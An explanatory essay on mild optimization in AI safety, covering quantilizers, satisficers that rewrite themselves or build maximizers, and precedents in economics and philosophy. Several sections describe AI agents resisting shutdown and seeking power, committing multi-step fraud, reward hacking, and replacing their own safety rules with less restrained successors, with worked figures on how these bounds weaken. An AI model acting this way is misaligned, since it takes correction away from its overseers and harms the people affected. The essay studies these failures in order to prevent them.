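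A reason for this neglect was that Taylor and colleagues held that a safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system's inability to come up with a particular strategy. Mildness that comes from saving effort depends on exactly that. They suggested penalizing a system for displaying high intelligence, in a way that leads it to reach its goal quickly and waste few resources. This resembles a penalty on deliberation, but they proposed it as a research topic and gave no rule for setting the penalty.

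A quantilizer that has to run on a real machine still faces the regress. If the score that marks the top fraction is known, q determines how many options the quantilizer draws on average. But it must also estimate the expected utility of each option it draws, and q doesn't determine how much time to spend on each estimate. By 1991, Russell and Wefald had worked out methods for valuing computation that address this kind of decision, and the quantilizer's definition allows designers to use them.

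### Could a satisficer build a maximizer?

The 2015 and 2016 proposals directly addressed only one objection to satisficing, Armstrong's worry about satisficers. MIRI's announcement calls it an "obvious objection" that a satisficer might build an expected utility maximizer, since maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice. The reply is that maximizing "is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize". If γ gives a very low probability to delegating decisions to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do it, even when doing so would raise its expected utility.

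By the cost bound, if handing control to a maximizer has a probability of one in a million under γ, a 0.01-quantilizer does it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. A satisficer's threshold on expected utility does not limit this probability.

But the equivalence between search and quantilization shows that the protection comes largely from the base distribution, γ. A satisficer that drew its options independently from the same γ and accepted 1 percent of them would also hand over control at most once in 10,000 decisions. A quantilizer would have little protection if its base distribution contained many routes to a maximizer. MIRI's reply therefore meets Armstrong's objection only if designers can supply a distribution in which such routes are rare, and the announcement qualifies the reply with the word "potentially".

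In Yudkowsky's more general version of the requirement, a system that builds a second AI to do hard optimization should not count as mild, even if building it takes little effort. He compared the system to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. Building an AI that optimizes no more strongly than the system itself could count as equally mild. He also wanted the measure of a system's optimization to include any optimizing processes that arise as side effects, inside the system or outside it.

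He credited quantilizing with progress on this problem, because a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer". *Embedded Agency* is less hopeful, arguing that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two assessments are compatible, because a low probability under γ can keep the agent from building a maximizer in a single decision without making the agent value quantilization.

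The 2016 agenda left more of the problem open than MIRI's announcement had. Taylor and colleagues hoped that other research would produce systems that don't try to modify themselves or move their computation into the outside world. Designers could then adjust a system's capabilities until it achieved good-enough results, without fear that it would gather more resources and start maximizing. This approach would return to mildness through limited computing, of the kind Simon and Horvitz had described, but with a guarantee that the limits stay in place.

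### Whom the proposals cited

Simon, Horvitz, Russell, Zilberstein, Ho and Ben-Haim had all published methods that resemble quantilization or mild optimization in some respect. Citations show which of these methods the later researchers acknowledged.

In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues write that Bostrom suggested agents that satisfice expected reward "in the sense of Simon (1956)". They cite that paper but not Simon's 1955 article, which contains the formal definition. The 1956 paper fits only loosely, because the foraging organism in it does not calculate expected reward.

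Russell wrote or co-wrote five works on the list, none of them about bounded optimality. They include his textbook with Peter Norvig, a paper on learning goals from behavior and a 2014 comment on the dangers of advanced AI. Taylor and colleagues quote the comment's warning that an optimizer will often set variables missing from its objective "to extreme values", and cite it for the observation that AI research has traditionally aimed at maximizing some objective. So they draw on Russell for the problem that mild optimization was meant to solve, but do not mention his earlier account of agents with limited computing power.

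The list contains nothing by Horvitz, Zilberstein, Ho or Ben-Haim. The phrase "bounded optimality" appears in it once, in the name of a 2015 workshop where Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman presented an abstract on learning the preferences of bounded agents. Taylor had published a paper with Stuhlmüller and Goodman in 2013, and the agenda's acknowledgments mention conversations with Evans. These contacts with people who worked on bounded optimality may have influenced the group indirectly, but the agenda doesn't connect the abstract to mild optimization.

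Arbital's article has no reference list and names none of the six. It lists thirteen alternative names for mild optimization, but mentions satisficing only to distinguish it from mild optimization. MIRI's announcement mentions satisficing without naming Simon.

Taylor's paper is the most important text for this question, but the comparison doesn't include its reference list. AAAI's web page for the workshop's papers, *AI, Ethics, and Society*, lists only the paper's title, and the announcement reproduces only the abstract, so neither is evidence that Taylor overlooked Horvitz, Ho or Ben-Haim.

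The recorded influences come from within alignment research. Taylor developed the quantilizer by reworking earlier forum ideas about learning a concept from positive examples alone and about an AI that acts as the best human advisor. The agenda credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with many of the initial ideas for its research directions. Its precedents for mild optimization come from machine learning and computer games, with no mention of operations research or control engineering. Simon's vocabulary became more prominent in the field later. For example, LessWrong lists a 2023 project called SatisfIA and two posts from April 2024 on "aspiration-based designs".

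## Does a quantilizer stay mild over time and when it builds other agents?

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, but this limit applies to a single decision. An AI system makes many decisions, some of which may concern its own design or that of other systems. If it quantilizes each decision separately, the limit can become too weak to matter within a few steps.

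### Repeated decisions

Suppose a company's AI system could commit a fraud that takes five steps. At each step, a human employee would have a one in ten chance of doing what the fraud requires, so a human would complete it once in 100,000 tries. The system ranks its options at each step by the total score it expects, and the fraud leads to the highest total. With q = 0.1, the next step of the fraud always fills the whole top tenth of the base distribution, so the system is certain to take all five steps.

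This is the worst case. An agent that quantilizes each of T steps separately can make a sequence of actions up to

(1/q)^T

times likelier than it was under the base distribution. For q = 0.1 and five steps, the factor is 100,000. Even with q = 0.5, it passes a million after 20 steps.

The factor doesn't grow like this in a case Taylor examined, where the harm from each decision depends on that decision alone. The expected harm of each decision is then at most 1/q times its base level, and so is the total expected harm. If an agent chooses among the 100 plans on five separate days, the total expected harm is 50 if it draws from the base distribution and 500 if it quantilizes with q = 0.1. But the chance of at least one disaster still rises with the number of decisions. The quantilizer has a 41 percent chance of taking plan 100 at least once in five days and a 90 percent chance in 22 days,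 compared with 5 and 20 percent for the base distribution.

Designers could keep the overall factor at 10 by using a larger q at each step. For five steps, q would have to be about 0.63 (the fifth root of 0.1). For 100 steps, it would have to be about 0.98, and the agent would do little more than imitate people.

### Quantilizing whole policies

The agent can instead quantilize once, over complete policies, each of which specifies what it will do in every situation it may meet. It ranks the policies people might follow by total measured utility and draws one from the top fraction q. The fraud then counts as a single option with a base probability of 1 in 100,000, so a 0.1-quantilizer commits it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

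The table shows the results of both methods over five days of choosing among the 100 plans. In the last row, the agent draws a complete five-day schedule from the top tenth of all schedules. The net column is utility minus harm, assuming that one unit of harm cancels one unit of utility.

| Method | Mean total measured utility | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base distribution | 252.5 | 50 | 202.5 |
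| Quantilize each day, q = 0.1 | 477.5 | 500 | −22.5 |
| Quantilize the whole schedule, q = 0.1 | 365 | 141 | 224 |

The last method loses about 112 points of measured utility but does less than a third of the harm of daily quantilizing. Plan 100 contributes only one day's score to a schedule, so most schedules in the top tenth don't include it.

According to SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, naive quantilizing over full policies soon becomes intractable because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent may meet. There are already 10 billion possible five-day schedules.

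In April 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, published a way around this for finite Markov decision processes. These are models with a limited number of states, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The designers supply a reference policy, σ (sigma), in place of the base distribution. For any policy π, let Zπ(s) be the share of time it spends in state s, with later time counting for less. Each state may carry a hidden penalty, and η (eta) is the average penalty under σ. The value that policy π guarantees is then

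(mean measured reward) − η × (the largest value of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s) in any state s).

Kosoy calls the policy with the highest guaranteed value "quantilal". The formula limits how much more time the agent spends in any state than the reference policy would, however many steps it takes to get there. Suppose completing the five-step fraud causes a harm of 1,000. The average harm under σ is 0.01, because people complete the fraud once in 100,000 times. A policy that always commits the fraud reaches the final state 100,000 times as often, so the formula subtracts the full harm, 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000.

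Kosoy proved that a computer can find the guaranteed value in time polynomial in the size of the model, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization in this setting. But the agent needs a complete model in advance and has to know which state it is in. The harm must also be a sum of penalties for individual states. If it depends on the order of events, the designers have to include that history in the description of each state, which can make the number of states enormous.

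### Experiments with agents that act over time

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues found a different problem with sampling policies. Their agent has no human demonstrations, so it chooses at random among policies that get a high observed reward. Suppose 1,000 policies lead to the same false reward, and ten others each lead to a different real reward. An agent that picks at random among all 1,010 will collect the false reward 99 percent of the time.

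They therefore based the choice on where the reward comes from. Their general agent looks for policies that get reward from separate sets of states and favors those that draw on more states. They described it as impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computing.

They tested a simpler agent on a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four other squares were worth 0.9, and the rest 0.1. For comparison, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action and usually takes the best, and a softmax version, which chooses randomly but favors higher-valued actions. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The quantilizing agents had thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on observed reward. The last column shows what an agent would earn if it picked one of the high-reward squares,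 real or false, with equal probability and stayed there.

| Squares worth 0.9 | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing agents | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four good squares, the results were close to what an even choice among the selected squares predicts. With one good square, they were worse than predicted, and raising the threshold made them worse still, although all three thresholds should select the same two squares. The experiment therefore supports the theory when good options clearly outnumber false ones. Choosing at random was not enough to avoid the false square, since the softmax agent also chose at random and still spent most of its time there.

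Carey used the whole-policy approach in his 2019 experiments, ranking complete recordings of people playing rather than single moves. In Mountain Car and Hopper, a smaller q led to a higher score on the misleading objective, as expected. In Video Pinball he found no clear trend, but his networks may not have learned to reproduce the best recordings, so this result is weak evidence about quantilization itself. The base distributions were also narrow. Carey made the Mountain Car recordings himself, and he and a student volunteer made the Hopper recordings in about four hours.

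### Choosing a successor

In response to Armstrong's worry, MIRI had argued that a quantilizer would rarely hand control to a maximizer if people rarely do so. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI doubted that quantilization would "tile", meaning that the agents a quantilizer builds, or improved versions of it, would use the same decision rule.

Both claims can be true of the same agent. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer has to choose a successor to work on the 100 plans. Human engineers would usually keep the same design, sometimes halve q to improve performance, and very rarely build a maximizer. The agent ranks the successors by the measured utility it expects from each.

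| Successor | Mean measured utility | Chosen by engineers | Chosen by the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 98 | 4.9% | 49% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95.5 | 95% | 50% |

The agent builds a maximizer only 1 percent of the time, ten times as often as the engineers do, so MIRI's point holds. But half the time it replaces itself with something less mild, because keeping its own q lowers its score on the only measure it uses. The only reason it has to keep q is that the engineers usually would.

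Suppose that each successor designs the next one in the same way and the engineers' habits don't change. The quantilizer with q = 0.05 never keeps its own design. It builds a maximizer 2 percent of the time and otherwise halves q again. After four halvings, q is below 1/100 and the agent takes plan 100 every time. The chance of reaching that point within ten redesigns is more than 99 percent, compared with about 1.1 percent if the engineers made the decisions. This is the same problem as the five-step fraud, because each redesign is another round of quantilizing.

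The two claims therefore rest on different assumptions. MIRI's reply considers one decision in which building a maximizer is a distinct and rare option. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that keeps improving itself, and ask whether anything in how it chooses favors keeping the rule it started with.

Yudkowsky's definition in *Reflective stability* describes an agent as stable "in some regard". A paperclip maximizer is stable with regard to its goal, since it builds only other paperclip maximizers. The quantilizer in the example is also stable in that way, because every successor pursues the same measured utility U, but the decision rule changes. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the formal results on trusting successors so far apply only to limited rules, such as satisficing. Satisficers thus have a result that quantilizers lack, but that result doesn't rule out a satisficer building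 a maximizer.

Quantilizing over whole policies gives a better defense. If the first agent makes one choice covering all ten redesigns, the chance of ending up with an agent that always takes plan 100 is at most ten times the engineers' 1.1 percent, or about 11 percent. More generally, suppose the designers know that human policies cause little hidden harm on average, including any harm done by agents built along the way. Then policies that create a very harmful optimizer must be rare under the base distribution, so the quantilizer will rarely choose them.

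The argument is valid, but most of the difficulty is in justifying its premise. Designers must be confident that people acting normally would hardly ever build a dangerous optimizer, which is hard to establish if those people are AI engineers. Even then, the agent might build successors with other decision rules, so the harm would be limited but the agent's mildness would not be reflectively stable.

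### Staying in operation

An agent can also become dangerous without changing its decision rule, by resisting shutdown or gathering resources. Turner and Tadepalli proved in 2022 that, for most goals, satisficers and some quantilizers tend to keep their options open, as maximizers do.

Their proof compares two sets of options, A and B, where B contains n copies of A. For example, A might contain only the option of being switched off, and B might contain two different states that the agent can reach by staying on. Among all the ways of shuffling a given assignment of utilities to outcomes, those that make the agent likelier to choose from B outnumber those that make it likelier to choose from A by at least n to 1. This holds for a satisficer that picks at random among options whose expected utility is above a threshold, for an agent that draws several options at random and takes the best,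 and for a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over the options.

That last condition matters a great deal. With three equally likely options and q = 0.1, the quantilizer takes the one with the highest utility, so it stays on in four of the six ways of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Now suppose the base distribution comes from people who accept shutdown 98 percent of the time and choose each of the two alternatives 1 percent of the time. If shutdown has the lowest utility, the alternatives fill 2 of the top 10 percentage points and shutdown fills the other 8, so the agent accepts shutdown 80 percent of the time. It accepts 90 percent of the time if shutdown ranks second, and always if shutdown ranks first. A quantilizer that imitates cooperative people can thus avoid the tendency, but the protection again comes from the base distribution.

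Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, who work on SatisfIA, have tried to avoid it in another way. Their agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, which they call an aspiration. It may not overshoot on average, whereas a satisficer may still maximize because it only has to reach at least the target. They proved that the agent can meet any target between the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve, provided its model of the world is correct.

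In one of their examples, an agent shops for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transportation, which gets it there two times in three. At the market it buys three apples or six. Suppose the target is an average of four. The agent can walk, then buy three apples with probability 2/3 and six with probability 1/3. Or it can take public transportation and buy six if it arrives. Both policies average four apples, but the second brings home none one time in three.

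An exact target doesn't make an agent safe by itself. Heitzig and colleagues point out that an agent told to restore the earth's average temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. When many policies meet the target, they want the agent to choose among them by general safety criteria, such as how much it changes its surroundings or how much power it acquires.

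This is also their reply to Turner's claim that no clever scheme based on expected utility escapes the tendency to seek power. A member of the project answered that the argument seemed to assume a random choice among policies, and that he had seen no formal proof of the general claim. The 2022 paper does contain a proof. It covers any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including that of an agent that meets a target and ignores everything else, and it doesn't require the agent to choose evenly among the options. But the other half of the reply holds. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that also considers how much power each policy gives it, because that agent uses more than expected utility. Nobody has shown that such an agent would be safe, though, and measuring power may take too much computation in a realistic environment.

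The project doesn't yet deal with successor agents. Its researchers require programmers to write the decision rule directly instead of letting it emerge from training. They treat the agent as separate from its environment and leave agents that are part of their environment for later work. A fixed rule would not stop an agent from building another agent with a different rule, unless the safety criteria counted that as a danger.

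### Best-of-n sampling and other limits on optimization

Developers of language models already use a relative of quantilization, best-of-n sampling. The chance that the system keeps a response a is at most the chance that it generates a at least once in n attempts:

P(a) ≤ 1 − (1 − γ(a))^n ≤ n × γ(a),

where γ(a) is the probability that the model produces a in one attempt. If a model gives a harmful response once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 16 gives that response at most 16 times in a million, however much the scoring program favors it.

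Repetition weakens this limit as well. Suppose a harmful plan takes five messages. The model would write each one time in 16, and each scores highest at its turn. The model would complete the plan about once in a million conversations. If the system picks the best of 16 responses at every turn, it completes the plan about 11 percent of the time. If it instead generates 16 whole conversations and keeps the best, the plan's probability is still at most 16 times the original. When developers train a model on the selected responses and then select again, each round starts from a new γ, so the limit applies to each round but not to the whole process.

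Google DeepMind doubts that limiting the strength of optimization is worth the lost performance. Its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites Taylor for the intuition that an agent needs more optimization to find a way of cheating than to find the behavior its designers want. But the company expects the loss of performance to be significant, because such limits weaken all of the agent's planning and action, including the safe parts. This is a forecast rather than an experimental result. It is most convincing for hard tasks, where people rarely succeed and a safe value of q would rule out most useful actions.

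Google DeepMind's plan also discusses limiting how far ahead an agent optimizes. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", develops this idea. Training rewards each step only for its short-term results and for the approval of an overseer, who judges the later consequences. In the five-step fraud, the agent would get no reward at the first step for profits that arrive at the fifth. According to the plan, the method can prevent language-model agents from cheating over several steps, including on a programming task where the agent writes tests before the code.

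*MONA* has no counterpart to the 1/q limit. The paper says that removing the incentive for such cheating is not guaranteed to prevent it. The researchers would have liked to prove that a shorter horizon always makes an agent less able to find high-reward strategies, but they give a counterexample in which the agent with the shorter horizon earns more. They argue instead that an agent is very unlikely to stumble on a complicated way of cheating that it isn't looking for. That seems reasonable when the early steps of a fraud have no other purpose, but less so when an overseer might approve each step for an innocent reason.

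More recent theory supports the basic case for restraint. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent whose designers can convey only a limited amount of information about what they want. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the resulting objective causes a catastrophe and does worse than an uninformed policy. But if the designers constrain the agent enough, it can improve on present performance. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law".

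With the 100 plans, too, a quantilizer with q = 0.45 has a better net result than either a maximizer or a draw from the base distribution. But the theorem shows only that there is an objective for which enough restraint leads to an improvement. Designers would still have to find that objective and the right degree of restraint, and keep the restraint in place as the system made further decisions or helped build its successors.

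## Did the older literature foresee that a satisficer could become a maximizer?

When Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficing AI might turn itself into a maximizer or build one, economists and philosophers had been writing for decades about agents that change how they choose. Several came close to his argument, but none of the best-known writers made it in full.

An older author foresaw the possibility only if three things are true:

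- The author describes an agent that follows a threshold rule.
- The agent can change that rule or build a successor with a different one.
- The author concludes that the agent may adopt maximizing.

In Armstrong's argument, the agent itself replaces its rule because the threshold allows or requires the change. An older work that describes only a drift in the agent's behavior towards the best option doesn't foresee this.

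### Rising aspirations

In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find. With the 100 plans, raising the threshold from 80 to 99 cuts the number of acceptable plans from 21 to 2. If the agent is equally likely to take any acceptable plan, its expected harm rises from about 48 to 500.

How far the level rises depends on what the agent counts as easy. If it draws plans at random and raises its threshold until an acceptable plan takes five draws on average, its expected harm is 50. An agent with a faster computer might count 100 draws as easy, and it would then accept only plan 100. Rising aspirations can therefore turn a satisficer into a maximizer in practice if searching is easy enough.

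Simon also allowed that an agent might set its threshold by a rational method. In his example, a house seller calculates the best acceptance price for each day. Each day the seller behaves like a satisficer, taking an offer above that price and refusing anything lower, but he follows a maximizer's plan overall.

This is the best evidence that Simon foresaw the problem, but it isn't sufficient. His seller was already maximizing when choosing the threshold, rather than starting with a threshold and later discovering a reason to maximize. Simon described a threshold that moves, and even one that a maximizer sets, but he didn't describe a satisficer that gives up satisficing.

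The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler came closer. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, proved that a satisficer whose aspiration level moves in the right way will eventually choose as an expected utility maximizer would. Their agent faces the same options again and again without knowing any probabilities. It gives each option the score

Σ (u − H), summed over every past occasion on which it chose that option,

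where u is the utility it received and H is its current aspiration level. An untried option scores zero. The agent takes the option with the highest score, so it stays with options whose average utility is above H and tries something new only when everything it has tried has fallen short.

The result requires the aspiration level to be both realistic and ambitious. A realistic level keeps moving towards the best average result so far. An ambitious level either starts very high or occasionally jumps above the best average so far.

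Suppose a diner can choose between restaurant A, which always gives a utility of 5, and restaurant B, which always gives 8. After each meal, the diner moves the aspiration level halfway towards the best average so far. If the level starts at 4 and the diner tries A first, A is satisfactory. The level rises towards 5 without passing it, and the diner never visits B. If the level starts at 12, A is disappointing and the diner tries B next. The level then falls towards 8, still above what A gives, and the diner goes to B from then on.

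Occasionally raising the level can also get a diner who started too low to leave A. If the level jumps to 6, A is no longer good enough, so the diner tries B and stays there.

When results are partly random, a high enough starting level makes it as likely as desired that the agent will end up choosing the best option almost every time. Jumps that never stop but become ever rarer make this certain, whatever the starting level. Gilboa and Schmeidler compare the jumps to the random noise that some search algorithms use to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. They conclude that such an agent will "learn" to be an expected-utility maximizer.

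If this agent chose among the 100 plans repeatedly and noticed only measured utility, it would eventually take plan 100 almost every time. Its expected harm would then approach the maximizer's 1,000 per decision.

In the theorem, a satisficer ends up behaving like a maximizer, and calculating the threshold doesn't require a maximizer. But the agent never decides to change. A fixed formula adjusts its aspiration level, and the agent keeps comparing results with that level in the same way. It doesn't consider what would happen if it became a maximizer, so the theorem would hold even for an agent that could not understand or alter its own rule.

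The result is also limited to a finite set of options that the agent faces many times. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that with infinitely many unrelated options, an agent with a high aspiration level would keep trying new ones forever. They welcomed the convergence because it showed that a seemingly shortsighted rule could lead to optimal choices. They predicted that a satisficer might end up choosing optimally, but did not anticipate Armstrong's reason for expecting this.

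### Competition between firms

Economists have also asked whether competition eliminates firms that satisfice. Armen Alchian raised the question in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), five years before Simon's article. He argued that "maximize profits" is useless advice under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. A firm survives if it makes a profit, even if another policy would have made more.

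Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, so before long only the travelers on that road are still driving. They were lucky, though an observer might admire their foresight. Similarly, the firms that survive may look as though they planned well when the market has merely removed the others.

He thought that this process might push the surviving firms "toward the unknowable optimum" but doubted that they would reach it. Milton Friedman was more confident, arguing in a 1953 essay that firms behave "as if they were seeking rationally to maximize their expected returns" because those that don't will tend to lose resources.

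Later work gives reasons to doubt Friedman's conclusion. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modeled firms with uncertain earnings that go bankrupt when they run out of capital. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain level of capital, because its owners would rather have the money now. Its reserves therefore never grow beyond that level, and a run of losses is almost certain to bankrupt it eventually.

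A less generous firm may last forever. Suppose, using invented numbers in a simple version of their model, that a firm starts with $4 million and earns $2 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. If it pays out a steady $1 million a year, the probability that it never goes bankrupt is

1 − e^(−2 × 1 × 4 / 2²) = 1 − e^(−2),

or about 86 percent. Dutta and Radner found that if new firms differ enough in their behavior, some of the non-maximizers will attract investors, and after a long time practically all the surviving firms will be non-maximizers.

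Blume and Easley, by contrast, found that when firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, only profit maximizers survive in the long run under reasonable conditions. Whether selection favors maximizers thus depends on the details of the market, including what firms do with their earnings.

Even if Friedman was right, selection usually doesn't meet the condition that the agent change its own rule. When a satisficing firm goes bankrupt, other firms take its place, but the firm itself hasn't become a maximizer.

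Alchian also considered firms that do change their own rules. They aim for positive profits, which amounts to a threshold on outcomes, and try to reach it by copying successful competitors or by trial and error. But he thought copying would usually spread rules of thumb, such as a customary markup on costs. Trial and error would reach the maximum only if the firm could compare each trial with the alternatives and every step towards the best policy were an improvement. Alchian compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again before it reaches the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, the firm can't tell whether its last change was an improvement.

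Alchian asked whether agents that have a threshold and can change their rules would end up maximizing, and he concluded that they probably wouldn't. He came closer to asking Armstrong's question than most later economists did. He gave the opposite answer, but he was writing about firms, which have far less insight into their own rules than Armstrong's AI does.

Sidney Winter brought Simon's idea into the theory of selection. His *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) compared the orthodox analysis of a competitive industry with a selection model. In such models, a firm keeps a profitable rule and looks for another when the rule stops being profitable. Winter and Richard Nelson later developed the approach in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which firms seek profits without maximizing them and the most profitable tend to drive out the rest. Competition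 can bring such an industry close to the result that maximizers would produce, although each firm may still be satisficing.

### People who bind their later selves

The game-show example is an instance of a problem that economists had studied since the 1950s, in which a person makes a plan today and foresees that he will abandon it tomorrow. The economist Robert Strotz analyzed this problem in a 1955–56 article that opens with Ulysses asking to be tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

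Strotz studied how people value the future. Suppose someone gives a dollar a weight of 1 if it comes today, 0.5 tomorrow and 0.4 the day after. Today, $15 in two days is worth 6 to him and $10 tomorrow is worth 5, so he plans to wait for the $15. But tomorrow the $10 will be worth 10 and the $15 only 7.5, so he will take the $10. Strotz described two sensible responses. The person can bind himself in advance, perhaps by locking the money away, or he can choose the best plan among those he will actually carry out.

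Sally, the satisficer in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, has a similar problem. To reach her threshold, she must later refuse an offer of 9 paperclips, but she foresees that she would accept it. Rewriting herself as a maximizer would prevent this, just as being tied to the mast kept Ulysses from steering toward the Sirens.

Sally differs from Strotz's saver, whose later self disagrees with the plan because he will want the $10 when the time comes. Her later self doesn't object to refusing the 9, because both 9 and 10 are good enough. She needs to bind herself only because her rule doesn't require her to wait for the better offer.

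Later writers proposed other solutions. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond discussed a person who wants to try an addictive drug and then stop, but who will not want to stop after trying it. A farsighted person avoids the drug. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", in which a person makes a plan and sticks to it because it was the plan. A resolute Sally would refuse the 9 without rewriting herself.

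The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that people who don't maximize expected utility can still be consistent if they take account of risks they have already run. His example was a mother who has one treat and two children and would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either child. After the toss, the loser asks her to toss again, since she prefers a toss to simply giving the treat to one of them. She refuses, because he has had his chance. Sally could reason the same way. If she remembered after winning that she might have got only 8, she would see that she needed 10 in this case to average 9 overall.

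Hammond came closest to an argument for becoming a maximizer. In 1988 he argued that, under certain assumptions, an agent must maximize expected utility for its choices to be consistent in every possible sequence of decisions. Together with Strotz's idea of binding oneself in advance, this supplies most of the reasoning behind Armstrong's example. An agent that foresees its own inconsistency has a reason to change how it will choose later, and maximizing expected utility is one way to remove the inconsistency.

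However, this literature was not about satisficers. Strotz's saver maximizes at every date, but with weights that change as time passes. Machina's mother has unusual preferences about risk but no threshold. The usual remedy restricts one particular later choice, whereas Sally changes her whole method of choosing. The theory of inconsistent choice explains why Sally rewrites herself, but seeing that a threshold could cause the problem would have taken another step.

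### Choosing one's own dispositions

Philosophers in the 1980s asked directly whether a rational person would choose to remain the kind of agent he is. In their examples, the agent changes its own decision rule, but usually moves away from maximizing.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a person who always does whatever will be best for himself. His car breaks down in a desert, and he offers a stranger a large reward for driving him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. Both know that he will then have no selfish reason to pay, and he lies too badly to convince the stranger otherwise, so the stranger leaves without him. He would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him, so his own aim gives him a reason to become that kind of person, if he can.

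The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted a straightforward maximizer with a constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people who are likely to cooperate in return. Suppose two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets nothing and the other gets 4. When everyone can tell which type the other person is, two constrained maximizers get 3 each, while a straightforward maximizer never gets more than 1.

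Constraint can pay even if people sometimes misjudge each other. Suppose half the population is constrained, and two constrained people recognize each other 80 percent of the time. When a constrained person meets a straightforward maximizer, the constrained person cooperates by mistake 20 percent of the time. The averages are then

- constrained: 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.7;
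- straightforward: 0.5 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3.

If both percentages were 50, the straightforward maximizer would do better, by 1.75 to 1.25. Gauthier's conclusion therefore depends on people being fairly good judges of character.

Game theorists had found a similar effect in simple machines, where a player may be better off with a less capable program. When two players with unlimited memory know how many rounds of this game they will play, they have no stable way to cooperate. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with sufficiently limited memory can mostly cooperate.

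All of these cases fall under Armstrong's exception, in which other agents penalize an agent for being a maximizer. The stranger in the desert leaves because the driver always does what is best for himself, and Gauthier's cooperators refuse to work with straightforward maximizers. Parfit and Gauthier therefore give reasons why a satisficer watched by other people might prefer to remain a satisficer.

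They did anticipate the general principle behind Armstrong's argument, that an agent who uses its rule for choosing actions to choose among rules may pick a different one. Sally's threshold is another example. But neither philosopher applied the principle to a satisficer, and their agents start as maximizers. The debate over satisficing usually assumed a change in the same direction, away from maximizing. For example, Byron mentions people who settle for a good enough price for a car to save time, which is a reason to start satisficing.

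### Programs that choose programs

Theorists of bounded optimality did, in a sense, notice that a satisficing program could lose to another program. Bounded optimality is about choosing the best program for a machine, and Russell and Subramanian wanted designers to be free to change the whole program, not just the aspiration level. Such designers will drop the satisficer whenever another program has a higher expected utility on the same machine. Armstrong's inequality compares a satisficer with a maximizer in the same way.

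In Armstrong's argument, though, the agent chooses the program, whereas Russell and Subramanian leave that choice to the designers. The designers want the best program rather than an acceptable one, so they have no threshold. An agent with a threshold would face Armstrong's problem if it chose the program itself, but the 1995 paper doesn't describe such an agent.

In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with one program for solving problems and another that searches for mathematical proofs, and it can rewrite both. It makes a change only after proving that doing so now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing the search.

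The initial program could be a satisficer. Suppose it picks at random among plans that score at least 80, for an average measured utility of 90. The machine would rewrite this program if it could prove that always taking plan 100 would raise the average to 100, and that this gain would exceed any utility lost by switching. The satisficer would then have become a maximizer without its designers' help, and the machine would do the full hidden harm.

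The Gödel machine is the clearest older example of an agent that replaces its own decision rule with a better optimizer. But it accepts a rewrite only if the rewrite raises expected utility, so the machine is trying to maximize from the start, and the satisficer is a component that it discards. To get Armstrong's argument, one would have to change the test so that the machine accepted any rewrite whose expected utility met a threshold, such as 80. The machine could then keep the satisficer or install a maximizer, and the test would favor neither.

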